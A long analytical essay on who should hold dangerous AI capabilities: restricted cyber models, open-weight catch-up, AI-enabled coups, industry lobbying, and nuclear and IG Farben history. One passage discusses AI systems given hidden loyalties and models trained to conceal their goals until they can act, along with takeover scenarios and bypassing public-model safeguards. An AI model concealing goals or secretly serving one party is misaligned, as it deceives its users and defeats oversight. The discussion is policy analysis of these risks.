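Developers acted on this argument when their models became very good at hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread before long and wanted to give defenders a head start.

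In June, Anthropic's Project Glasswing cybersecurity program admitted about 150 more organisations, including power, water and health care companies. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly gained access too (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026).

OpenAI favoured wider access. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it announced plans to admit thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, and rejected the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But it gave its least restricted model to a smaller vetted group first, and did the same in November with GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security specialists. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that Google also lets vetted defenders use one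 of its strongest models without the usual limits on hacking.

| Model | Date | Who could use it | Who chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About 50 organisations, rising to about 200 in June | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | April 2026 | Vetted security companies, other organisations and researchers | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5, after a government order | Late June 2026 | A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers | Anthropic and the US government |
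| Claude Mythos 5.1 and later, top tier | From October 2026 | Up to 25 people at each organisation approved to test critical systems | Anthropic, working with the US government |
| GPT-6 Cyber | November 2026 | A few approved customers at first | OpenAI |

Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with safeguards that block some requests about hacking and biology. Soon afterwards, on 12 June, government officials barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to either model because they feared that users could get around the safeguards. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that Anthropic responded by switching off both models worldwide.

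The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on procedures for future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government can reimpose the controls and that some European politicians called this power a "kill switch". An executive order signed that month set up a voluntary process for developers and officials to choose early users together. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

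The companies still make most of these decisions, and they also profit from them. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Selective access lets a developer sell a dangerous model without offering it to everyone. Shao describes security products as an important part of OpenAI's plan to win more business customers. The lists of approved users may therefore partly reflect commercial interests.

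### Could one attacker cause mass harm?

OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of Linux, which runs many of the world's servers. Shao reports that 588 of the flaws were previously unknown, and that the attacks could give someone with an ordinary account complete control of a machine.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest network in every completed run. The models had no human help. The testers had not planted a way in, but they had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.

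Breaking into a network does not by itself cause mass harm. Unlike a pathogen, which can spread from person to person, a hacker needs a weakness in each kind of system, and victims can often restore what they lose. An attack is most likely to become a national emergency when many people depend on the same target, as hospitals did on Change Healthcare. Concentration among suppliers therefore makes each hacker more dangerous, even if limiting hacking tools to a few firms would leave fewer hackers.

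The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. This suggests that AI had made familiar attacks more common, not that one person could now harm millions. But a catastrophic attack would be rare, so a few months without one are only weak evidence against the first premise.

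### Would more holders mean more misuse?

Defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that advances in automated flaw-finding have tended to favour defenders. They also point out that a model often cannot tell whether a request is malicious, because that depends on what the user does with the answer. They would put the main defences outside the model, for example in email filters that catch fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them.

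A small model shows when wider access would help. Suppose a program has one serious flaw. Attackers find it at an average rate of a per month and defenders at a rate of d, and users take T months to install the fix once defenders have found the flaw. The chance that attackers find it while it is still open is

1 − [d/(a + d)] × e^(−aT)

The fraction in square brackets is the chance that defenders find the flaw first. The last term is the chance that attackers still have not found it by the time users install the fix.

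Let a be 0.01 and d be 0.99, so that defenders do 99 percent of the searching. A new tool then makes its users search ten times as fast.

| Time to install the fix | Nobody has the tool | Everyone has it | Only defenders have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| One week | 1.2% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| Three months | 3.9% | 27% | 3.1% |

If repairs were instant, giving the tool to everyone would make no difference, because defenders would keep their advantage. With a three-month delay, it would make a successful attack about seven times as likely. Limiting the tool to defenders gives the best result in every row, but helps only slightly when repairs are slow. The numbers are illustrative, and the last column assumes that the developer gives access to every useful defender and no attackers. The model also leaves out the possibility that attackers learn where to look from a published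 fix.

Evidence suggests that defenders are slower than attackers to benefit from AI. Martin reports that David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* also states that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that criminals lose little when an attack fails, while a faulty repair can crash a working system, as CrowdStrike's update did.

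However, software makers were fixing flaws at an extraordinary rate by autumn. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) describes a speech in which the NCSC's chief executive said the Linux project alone had fixed more than a thousand in October. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws. The second premise therefore holds for software only if fixes reach users too slowly, and how quickly they arrive varies greatly from one system to another.

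### How long can a few holders keep it?

A developer can lose exclusive control of a capability if someone steals it or builds it independently. Theft is more rewarding when few developers have the capability, because criminals and foreign governments cannot easily get it elsewhere. A thief who copied a model's weights could use them indefinitely.

Outsiders could also gain access through approved customers. If each of 200 organisations had an independent 1 percent chance of letting an outsider use its access in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be 87 percent. This is less serious than losing the weights, because the developer can cut off a stolen account. To reduce the risk, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires organisations in its upper two tiers to run background checks, control the devices their staff use and replace access keys at least every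 seven days. Anthropic also normally keeps records of how customers in the programme use its models.

The public model, Fable 5.2, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Someone who got past Fable's safeguards might therefore reach some of the abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted users. Wingrove and Metz report that Anthropic believes no developer can yet make such safeguards perfect.

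Even without theft, other developers catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the frontier on hacking through most of 2025, but four to seven months behind by July 2026. That month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint evaluation by the British institute and its American counterpart, placed Moonshot AI's new model well below the latest frontier models.

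By December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about as good as Anthropic's Mythos 5 at hacking three new test networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had announced Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, so exclusive access to that level of ability lasted about five months. Kimi refused none of the tests. Each successful attack cost about $42 to run, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026).

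Restriction kept most attackers from using Mythos 5 during the five months Moonshot took to catch up. Moonshot would have needed at least some of that time even if Anthropic had sold the model to everyone. Restriction may also have slowed Moonshot, because developers can train models on a rival's answers, but the test results cannot show whether it did.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February estimate that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lead of four to seven months lets closed models complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open-weight models can. Later models exceeded the trend, so the advantage may be larger. A developer can therefore stay ahead of its followers even though they soon match any particular ability it has.

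In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) had already argued in June that keeping dangerous models from criminals was "an unwinnable battle". He wanted governments to prepare for everyone being able to run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. The Kimi result supports much of his prediction, although the largest open-weight models still require expensive hardware.

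The NCSC's November report describes attackers getting around restrictions by using cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. It attributes the low cost of the new attacks largely to combining these with widely available hacking software, much of which began as a tool for testing defences.

Restricting access to the models best at finding new flaws did not prevent the rise in attacks, but it may have limited it. Criminals exploited old weaknesses, as one would expect if they lacked access to those models. But they might have done the same with access, since old weaknesses were plentiful and easy to use.

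### What defenders can do with the time

The most direct use of a lead is to find and fix software flaws before attackers have a comparable model. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview to this work. OpenAI reported the flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found in Linux and the Firefox browser to the maintainers, who have fixed them, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*.

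Maintainers can also redesign software so that whole classes of attack no longer work. This takes longer than fixing one flaw but should also protect against attacks made with later models. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a fund that offers $35 million in credits for such redesigns and for repairs to widely used open-source software. Many of these projects rely on volunteers, who could not otherwise afford much use of the strongest models.

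While access is restricted, developers can build safeguards for a public version. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public about two months after the restricted Mythos Preview. It deliberately made the first safeguards cautious, and Axios reported that they would block some legitimate security work.

Five months is enough for a web browser that updates itself within days, but much too short for a factory controller or hospital scanner that may run for years without an update. Owners of such equipment may do better to disconnect it from the internet, limit who can log in and prepare to work without it. These measures also protect against attackers who do not use AI.

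Defenders must repeat the work with each generation of models. Shao reports that GPT-6 Cyber produced working attacks on more than five times as many Linux flaws as GPT-5.6 Sol had in a July study. But if open-weight models stay about five months behind closed ones, defenders can use each new closed model to look for the flaws that anyone with an open-weight model will be able to find a few months later.

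### The case for open weights

Open-weight models give users an independence that closed models cannot. A hospital can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to its own systems and keep using it if the developer closes or a foreign government objects. During the controls of June 2026, people who relied on Fable 5 lost access because of a decision they could not influence, while downloaded copies of Kimi would have kept working. AISI also lists open collaboration and some kinds of safety research among the benefits of open-weight models.

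The objection to publishing a model's weights is that they can't be recalled if the model proves more dangerous than expected. Hendrycks and colleagues propose requiring developers to show minimal risk before release, which would allow time for tests. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within eleven days of launching the model, which left governments little time to examine it and defenders even less to respond.

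In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist and entrepreneur Andy Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people attack computers or develop biological weapons. But he objects to a "permissioned frontier", where a few private companies decide who may do advanced research and what they may study. He points to an Anthropic policy that could secretly worsen a model's answers when users appeared to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski thinks the company was wrong to assume the choice was its to make.

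Konwinski also argues that medicine and aviation became safer because many people could examine mistakes and challenge accepted ideas, and that AI needs the same scrutiny. He compares AI with the internet, which grew quickly because its designers let anyone build on it without asking permission. The comparison supports his point about innovation better than his point about safety, since the same openness lets criminals reach victims anywhere in the world.

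He proposes a research commons, with public and charitable funding, that would give scientists from many institutions access to advanced models and enough computing power to study them. He does not want developers to publish everything, but the commons would let more people check the companies' work. If those models were dangerous, someone would still have to decide which scientists to admit, though it would no longer be the companies.

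Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly against restriction because, as capable models become cheaper to build, governments would need increasingly intrusive controls to keep them from spreading. Those controls would leave fewer companies in the market and make society more dependent on their safeguards, so a single failure in those safeguards could do more damage. They prefer resilience, which means preparing institutions to prevent, withstand and recover from attacks whichever model the attackers use.

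### Two disputes about facts

Although their conclusions differ, these writers all regard misuse as a real danger and worry about leaving powerful AI to a few organisations. Much of their disagreement depends on how large an advantage attack has over defence and how long a lead lasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position is strongest where defenders can find and repair flaws quickly, because wide access then does little harm and lets more people protect themselves. The case for restriction is strongest where a weakness takes years to fix or has no remedy, because extra defenders then cannot make up for even a few extra attackers. Biological weapons may be closer to the second case than most software is, since nobody can update the human body as they would software. Conclusions about hacking therefore may not apply to other dangerous capabilities.

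The evidence on hacking is fairly clear that restricting a capability delays its spread but can't prevent it permanently. Estimates of the delay range from four to seven months. The delay would grow if the leading open-weight developers stopped publishing their best models, and theft of a frontier model's weights could end it immediately.

A developer's lead is valuable if it lasts longer than defenders need to make repairs, as it probably does for much modern software. The developer could then restrict a model at first and give more people access as repairs reached users. Where repairs take longer than the lead, restriction only delays the danger, and the owners of vulnerable systems need protection that will still work when attackers have the same model.

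## What the people who control a leading firm could do with it

When a developer restricts a dangerous model to approved users, the developer still has full use of it. Its leaders could use the model against other people's interests even if the model had no faults and did exactly what they asked.

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* defines power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants even when others resist, a definition adapted from the sociologist Max Weber. The leaders of an AI company might gain power suddenly, by overthrowing a government, or gradually, by shaping the laws that apply to them.

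### Why a coup needs many people

Even a dictator relies on soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running. Because these people can refuse, they each hold some power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this restraint. If AI systems and robots could do all these jobs, a very small group, or even one person, might seize power in an established democracy.

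A simple calculation shows how much the restraint matters. Suppose a plot needs k people, and each independently has a probability q of refusing and exposing it. The chance that nobody does so is

(1 − q)ᵏ

If each person has a 5 percent chance (q) of stopping a plot, one that needs 100 people has a 0.6 percent chance of succeeding, while one that needs five has a 77 percent chance. Halving q to 2.5 percent raises the 100-person plot's chance only to 8 percent. These figures assume that people decide independently, which real people do not. A soldier who expects a coup to succeed is more likely to join it, which is one reason large plots sometimes work.

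A talented general can win wars but can also lead a coup, so dictators often choose loyal subordinates over able ones and end up with a badly run state. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarises an argument he made with Bruce Schneier that AI could help rulers avoid this problem by letting them watch their subordinates more closely or replace them.

Replacing people on this scale would take an enormous number of AI systems. Davidson and colleagues start from a forecast that the largest AI company will have enough chips in 2030 for about 10²³ operations a second. Estimates of the human brain's computation run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. If AI can by then do as much as a person with the same amount of computation, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion such systems. This range is too wide to be much use as a forecast,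 but even 1 million is more than the number of soldiers in most armies.

### Loyal systems, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues describe three conditions that would make a coup more likely, one of which is an AI workforce that obeys the head of an institution even when the orders are illegal. They worry most about armed forces, where competition with other countries could lead commanders to adopt autonomous weapons before adequate safeguards exist. A head of state who already commands the military is better placed to exploit this than a company is.

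A company's leaders are better placed to give an AI system a hidden loyalty, so that it appears to serve its users and follow the law while secretly advancing someone else's interests. If a developer relied on AI to build its next models, a loyalty planted in one generation might pass to the next and eventually reach systems that governments use. Researchers have trained models that conceal their goals until they get a chance to act on them. These experiments show that hidden aims are possible, but not that loyalty to a particular person would survive several generations of models and a government's own tests.

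The remaining condition is exclusive access to the strongest systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a hypothetical executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted use of a company's next model. The group could justify this arrangement on security grounds. The group would then have far better advice on strategy, persuasion and hacking than anyone trying to restrain it.

Exclusive access is the condition most closely tied to concentration. Davidson and colleagues think the risk of a coup is significantly higher if only one project is developing frontier AI, because no rival then has a comparable system. More companies also mean more executives who might try, however. Suppose the leaders of each company are equally likely to attempt a takeover, and that this is rare. An attempt succeeds with probability w₁ if there is one leading company and wₙ if there are n. The single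 company is then the more dangerous arrangement if

w₁ > n × wₙ

With three companies, more people might make an attempt, so rivals would have to reduce each attempt's chance of success by more than two thirds to make up for it. That seems plausible while the three have similar systems, but nobody has the data to check it.

The argument also requires someone who wants power. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how common such people are, though they think the most likely culprit would at first want much less than control of a country. The argument further requires AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when they wrote. Such AI may arrive soon. In November 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a one in three chance that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) that could overthrow a government would arrive within a year if development does not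 slow, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

Existing autocracies have had mixed results with AI. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes AI as a crucial tool of repression, but one that also helps activists organise and makes corruption harder to hide. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) also finds inherent weaknesses in AI as a tool of repression. But today's autocrats still depend on human officials and soldiers, so their experience is a poor guide to what would happen without that dependence.

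### How a few months' lead could grow

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the past couple of years. Cotra (2026) explains in *Could a company overpower nations?* why such a small gap might become dangerous. If AI greatly accelerated AI research, a lead of a few months would put a firm much further ahead than it does now.

If capability doubles every d months, a company with a lead of m months is 2^(m/d) times as capable as its nearest rival. A four-month lead makes it twice as capable if capability doubles every four months, 16 times as capable if it doubles every month, and 256 times as capable if it doubles about every two weeks. Capability has no natural unit, so these numbers only illustrate how the gap from a fixed lead in months could grow as doubling speeds up.

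Cotra describes two ways the leading company could threaten its government. If only the company's AI could defend the country against equally advanced AI, the police and armed forces would have to rely on it, which would put them at risk if it were loyal to the company's chief executive. The company could also refuse to sell its best systems and use them to develop its own weapons. Both threats depend on very rapid progress, because rivals and officials would have time to catch up if research sped up only a little.

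Keeping several companies at a similar level would help, but Cotra warns that a closer race leaves less time for safety work. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Outsiders would check that companies did both. The sales requirement would conflict with keeping the strongest hacking models away from criminals. A government might get most of the benefit by giving independent examiners the same access as the company's own staff.

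### The Forethought estimate

In November 2026, Forethought, the research organisation that also published *AI-Enabled Coups*, released *Paths to extreme power concentration*, which estimates the probabilities of these dangers. The writer, who uses the name nonplus (2026), gives a chance of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future.

The estimate is conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and on AI systems reliably doing what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance that both would happen would put the overall chance of this outcome by these routes at about 11.5 percent.

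Some of the figures are gut estimates, and the others come from a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. nonplus gives wide ranges for the figures. The ranking of the routes is probably more informative than the total, because it depends on reasons that a reader can examine.

Company leaders account for about 8 of the 23 percentage points, while routes that involve a head of government account for more than half of the total. The two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government allying with a leading AI company. nonplus attributes the low figure for company leaders to the difficulty a company would have in getting past its own government, so the 8 points appear to exclude this alliance. If so, AI companies are involved in considerably more than a third of the danger.

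### Can governments still overrule companies?

A government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. In June 2026, a single order from American officials led Anthropic to switch off two of its best models worldwide. Companies are also still small compared with large states. None earns as much as 1 percent of the world's income, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*.

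This objection is persuasive for the AI companies of 2026, which need the state's courts, electricity supply and permission to operate. It is weaker in Cotra's scenario, where the government depends on the company for defence. Officials must also notice the danger in time, and they could notice it later if a company used its best models only in-house.

A government that overrules a company may take over its power rather than disperse it. In a comment on Cotra's article, a reader named Linch argued that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. The executive branch might then set the goals of the strongest AI systems and decide who may use them. Unlike the chief executive of an AI company, a president or prime minister already has legal authority and command of the armed forces, so controlling the AI would give them one of the few powers they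 lack.

An alliance between a head of government and a company's chief executive would combine all of these, and concentration could make one easier to form. A head of government who wanted AI systems personally loyal to them would need the help of only one chief executive if there were one leading company, but would have to win over or coerce several if there were more. Any company that refused could warn the public and offer its own systems to the legislature or the courts. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise governments to buy military AI from several independent suppliers, and to avoid pooling development in one project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

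### IG Farben and the Nazi government

The framers of the Celler-Kefauver Act, a 1950 American law that restricted mergers, argued that industrial concentration in Germany had enabled the rise of Nazism. In *Antitrust and Democracy*, the legal scholar Daniel Crane tests this claim on IG Farben, the chemical giant formed in 1925 when Germany's leading dye makers merged.

American occupation officials believed the claim and acted on it. They set up a branch to break up German cartels, groups of companies that agree not to compete, and told its staff to teach Germans that political democracy could not long survive without economic democracy. Crane recounts in *De-Nazifying by De-Cartelizing* that the project closed in 1949 with one major success, the breakup of IG Farben. American generals were among those who protected the other large companies on the branch's list.

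German big business largely opposed Hitler in the crucial years of his rise, which counts against the idea that monopolies brought him to power. From 1933 onwards, after he had become chancellor, companies and the regime had what *Fascism and Monopoly* (Crane, 2020) calls a "Faustian" bargain, in which the regime let companies earn monopoly profits and the companies supported the regime.

Concentration seems to have mattered more for what the Nazi government could do once it was in office. In 1933 it made membership of cartels compulsory, which gave officials a way to control whole industries. Crane cites the US War Department's view that the Nazis would have been "helpless" without the companies' administrative machinery, and contrasts this with Hitler's less secure hold on the civil service, the army and the churches. He adds that a reorganisation of IG Farben in 1937 and 1938 left fewer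 people inside the company with a say in its decisions. By making cartel membership compulsory, however, the dictatorship itself created some of the concentration that served it.

Scholars still disagree about whether economic concentration helps bring dictators to power. In 2018 the law professor Tim Wu wrote that extreme concentration creates conditions ripe for dictatorship, although he also blamed the Nazis' rise on the Great Depression, anti-Semitism, fear of communism and weak institutions. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in a critique of Wu's history from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, replied that one of the books Wu relied on shows how IG Farben profited from Nazi war aims and helped build the Holocaust, but not how concentration brings such regimes to power.

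In *Fascism and Monopoly*, Crane doubts that competition enforcement needs a major change, because most of the conduct that concentrated German industry in the 1920s would be illegal under today's American law. This is less reassuring about AI, because competition law generally allows a company to become dominant by building a better product, and a frontier developer could do so without forming a cartel or buying a rival.

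The case of IG Farben is therefore evidence that an alliance between a government and a firm can be dangerous, but it gives little support to the idea that a company would seize power for itself. It is also a single case from a country with many other troubles, and a fair test would include countries that had equally concentrated industries but stayed democratic. Even Hitler's government relied on millions of soldiers, officials and workers to the end.

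### Money and access

Companies can gain power over the rules that govern them without breaking any law. Concentration may make this easier because, as the economist Mancur Olson described in 1965, when many firms would benefit from the same effort, each is tempted to let the others pay for it. Suppose a change in the law would be worth $1 billion to an industry and a campaign for it would cost $200 million. A firm that expected half the benefit, or $500 million, would pay for the campaign alone if necessary. If ten equal firms each expected $100 million, none would pay for it alone. They could still share the cost through a trade association, but they would first have to agree to do so.

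*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how such influence might build on itself. Companies that profit from replacing workers with AI would use their wealth to shape policy and public opinion, and the resulting policies would make them wealthier. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to listen to its citizens. This could happen without anyone planning a coup and without an obvious moment to resist.

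The American elections of 2026 were an early test of how much influence the AI industry can buy. The largest AI campaign network, Leading the Future, got much of its money from OpenAI executives and investors. It worked through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. According to Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, the network aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promoted them.

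One of those lawmakers was Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature and was running for Congress. Leading the Future and the Public First network, which favours regulation, together spent $50.7 million on primary elections, including $21.3 million on his race. He lost in June, but this does not prove that the industry defeated him, since some of the money supported him and candidates lose for many reasons. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

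These figures come from Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), which found that the super PACs changed tactics after a backlash from both parties. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that by late October only 5 percent of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleged that this broke disclosure rules.

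Most of the Republicans the industry's groups backed in November lost, including the South Carolina candidate on whom they spent the most in the general election, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported that opposition to AI data centres helped Democrats in important races as they won control of Congress.

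Together, the cryptocurrency and AI industries spent $250 million on the election. According to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by 4 November. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those twelve races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of this was probably cryptocurrency money, since Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White adds that the groups won every race their candidates were always going to win, so a simple count of victories would greatly overstate their effectiveness.

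The results are good evidence that a wealthy industry cannot simply choose the legislature when voters care about the subject. They are weaker evidence about the industry's overall influence, because a state legislator who saw $21.3 million spent on a colleague's race might quietly drop a bill, and this would not show up in election results.

Companies can also gain influence by hiring people whom officials know and trust. Matt Clifford, who had advised the British prime minister on AI, joined Anthropic in 2026. In the opinion article *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, Darling (2026) objected that British start-ups would now have to compete against the country's best-connected AI lobbyist, who was supposed to be their champion. The appointment shows that a rich company can buy access, but it doesn't show that any decision changed as a result.

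### Promises that companies can rewrite

Where legislators have not set rules, the public depends on companies' promises, and leading developers have loosened some of theirs. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to pursue weapons or surveillance that violates international norms. Two months later OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. The new version allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the situation had changed, announce the decision and check that it did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm.

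OpenAI's clause fits the argument about racing better than the argument about market power, because it applies only when a competitor has been less careful. A monopolist would not have that excuse, but if it broke a promise, disappointed customers could not switch to a rival.

Governments have sometimes endorsed self-regulation instead of replacing it. The accord that AI executives and the president signed at the White House in September 2026 is only "morally binding", so none of the companies has to obey it. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and that no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties.

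Some critics think such promises are worthless. rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, complains that developers agreed to slow down and then released models that beat their previous ones. Those releases alone do not show bad faith, because Dario Amodei proposed improving models more slowly and wrote that progress would still seem fast. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company kept its word unless they know how fast its unreleased models are improving, and the company decides whether to publish that.

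## Nuclear technology and dangerous pathogens: what happened when few held them

For decades, governments have tried to keep nuclear weapons and the most dangerous pathogens in few hands, so there is a long record of what the holders did. That record is useful only if one separates the number of holders from what each could do and how closely outsiders inspected them.

### The American monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* also created a monopoly inside the country by giving the government control over the production, ownership and use of fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. A civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the work from the Army. The act revoked patents on inventions useful only for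 making this material or for atomic weapons, and entitled their owners to compensation. *Public Law 703* (1954) first allowed private companies to build and run reactors under licence.

Control by a single country did not prevent the deliberate use of nuclear weapons. The United States carried out the only nuclear attacks in history, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, when no other country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. But it was already fighting a world war, and it made no further nuclear attacks during the four years its monopoly lasted.

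The commission also had little outside restraint, because it both built weapons and set the radiation safety rules. In March 1954 it tested a bomb in the Marshall Islands that exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. Fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Congress did not move safety regulation to a separate agency until 1974.

Secrecy delayed other countries' work on nuclear weapons but gave some of them more reason to build their own. The 1946 Act ended most American nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had worked on the wartime bomb, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. The Soviet Union tested one sooner, with help from spies inside the American project.

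### A plan for one international owner

American officials knew the monopoly would not last. The State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which historians usually call the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, proposed giving the most dangerous work to a new international body, the Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own uranium mines and run the plants that made fissionable material, while countries could still do safer work, such as producing radioactive isotopes for medicine.

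*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* rejected a system based on inspection alone because countries would still be rivals. A plant that makes plutonium for power stations can also make it for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended. The report instead proposed that only an international authority could lawfully own and run such plants, which would make any national plant a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no government could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its territory.

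In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations. He added automatic punishment for violations (Carnegie Endowment, 2005) and insisted that no country could veto it. The UN commission reviewing the plan approved it that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

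One obstacle to international control was disagreement over the order of steps. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the United States would reduce its arsenal only as each stage of control took effect, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb before serious negotiations began. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop its own project while its rival still had bombs, whereas under the Soviet plan the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check for secret work elsewhere. Proposals for a joint international AI project raise the same problem.

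Better terms might not have saved the plan. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. The United States kept building bombs and exploded two at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks. Adopting the plan would have required the two countries to set aside much of the rivalry it was meant to end.

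### Waltz and Sagan on the spread of nuclear weapons

In 1981 Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, argued that the slow spread of nuclear weapons could make war less likely. Anyone who attacks a nuclear-armed state risks losing whole cities, and a state can make that threat with only a few bombs that would survive a first strike. Waltz thought this would make even rash rulers cautious.

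Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, replied that the military organisations that look after the weapons have their own habits and interests. Officers may want to strike before a rival is ready, or may neglect the expensive measures that protect weapons from attack. Complicated systems also fail in ways nobody planned for. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which sent pilots running to nuclear-armed fighters. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

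Waltz and Sagan could both claim support from later events. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought a war in Kashmir the next year, but it stayed small. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, the kind of mistake Sagan feared. Pakistan did not retaliate, showing the caution Waltz expected.

The long absence of nuclear war does not settle the dispute either. If the chance of one had been 1 percent every year since 1949, the world would still have had a 46 percent chance of avoiding it until now.

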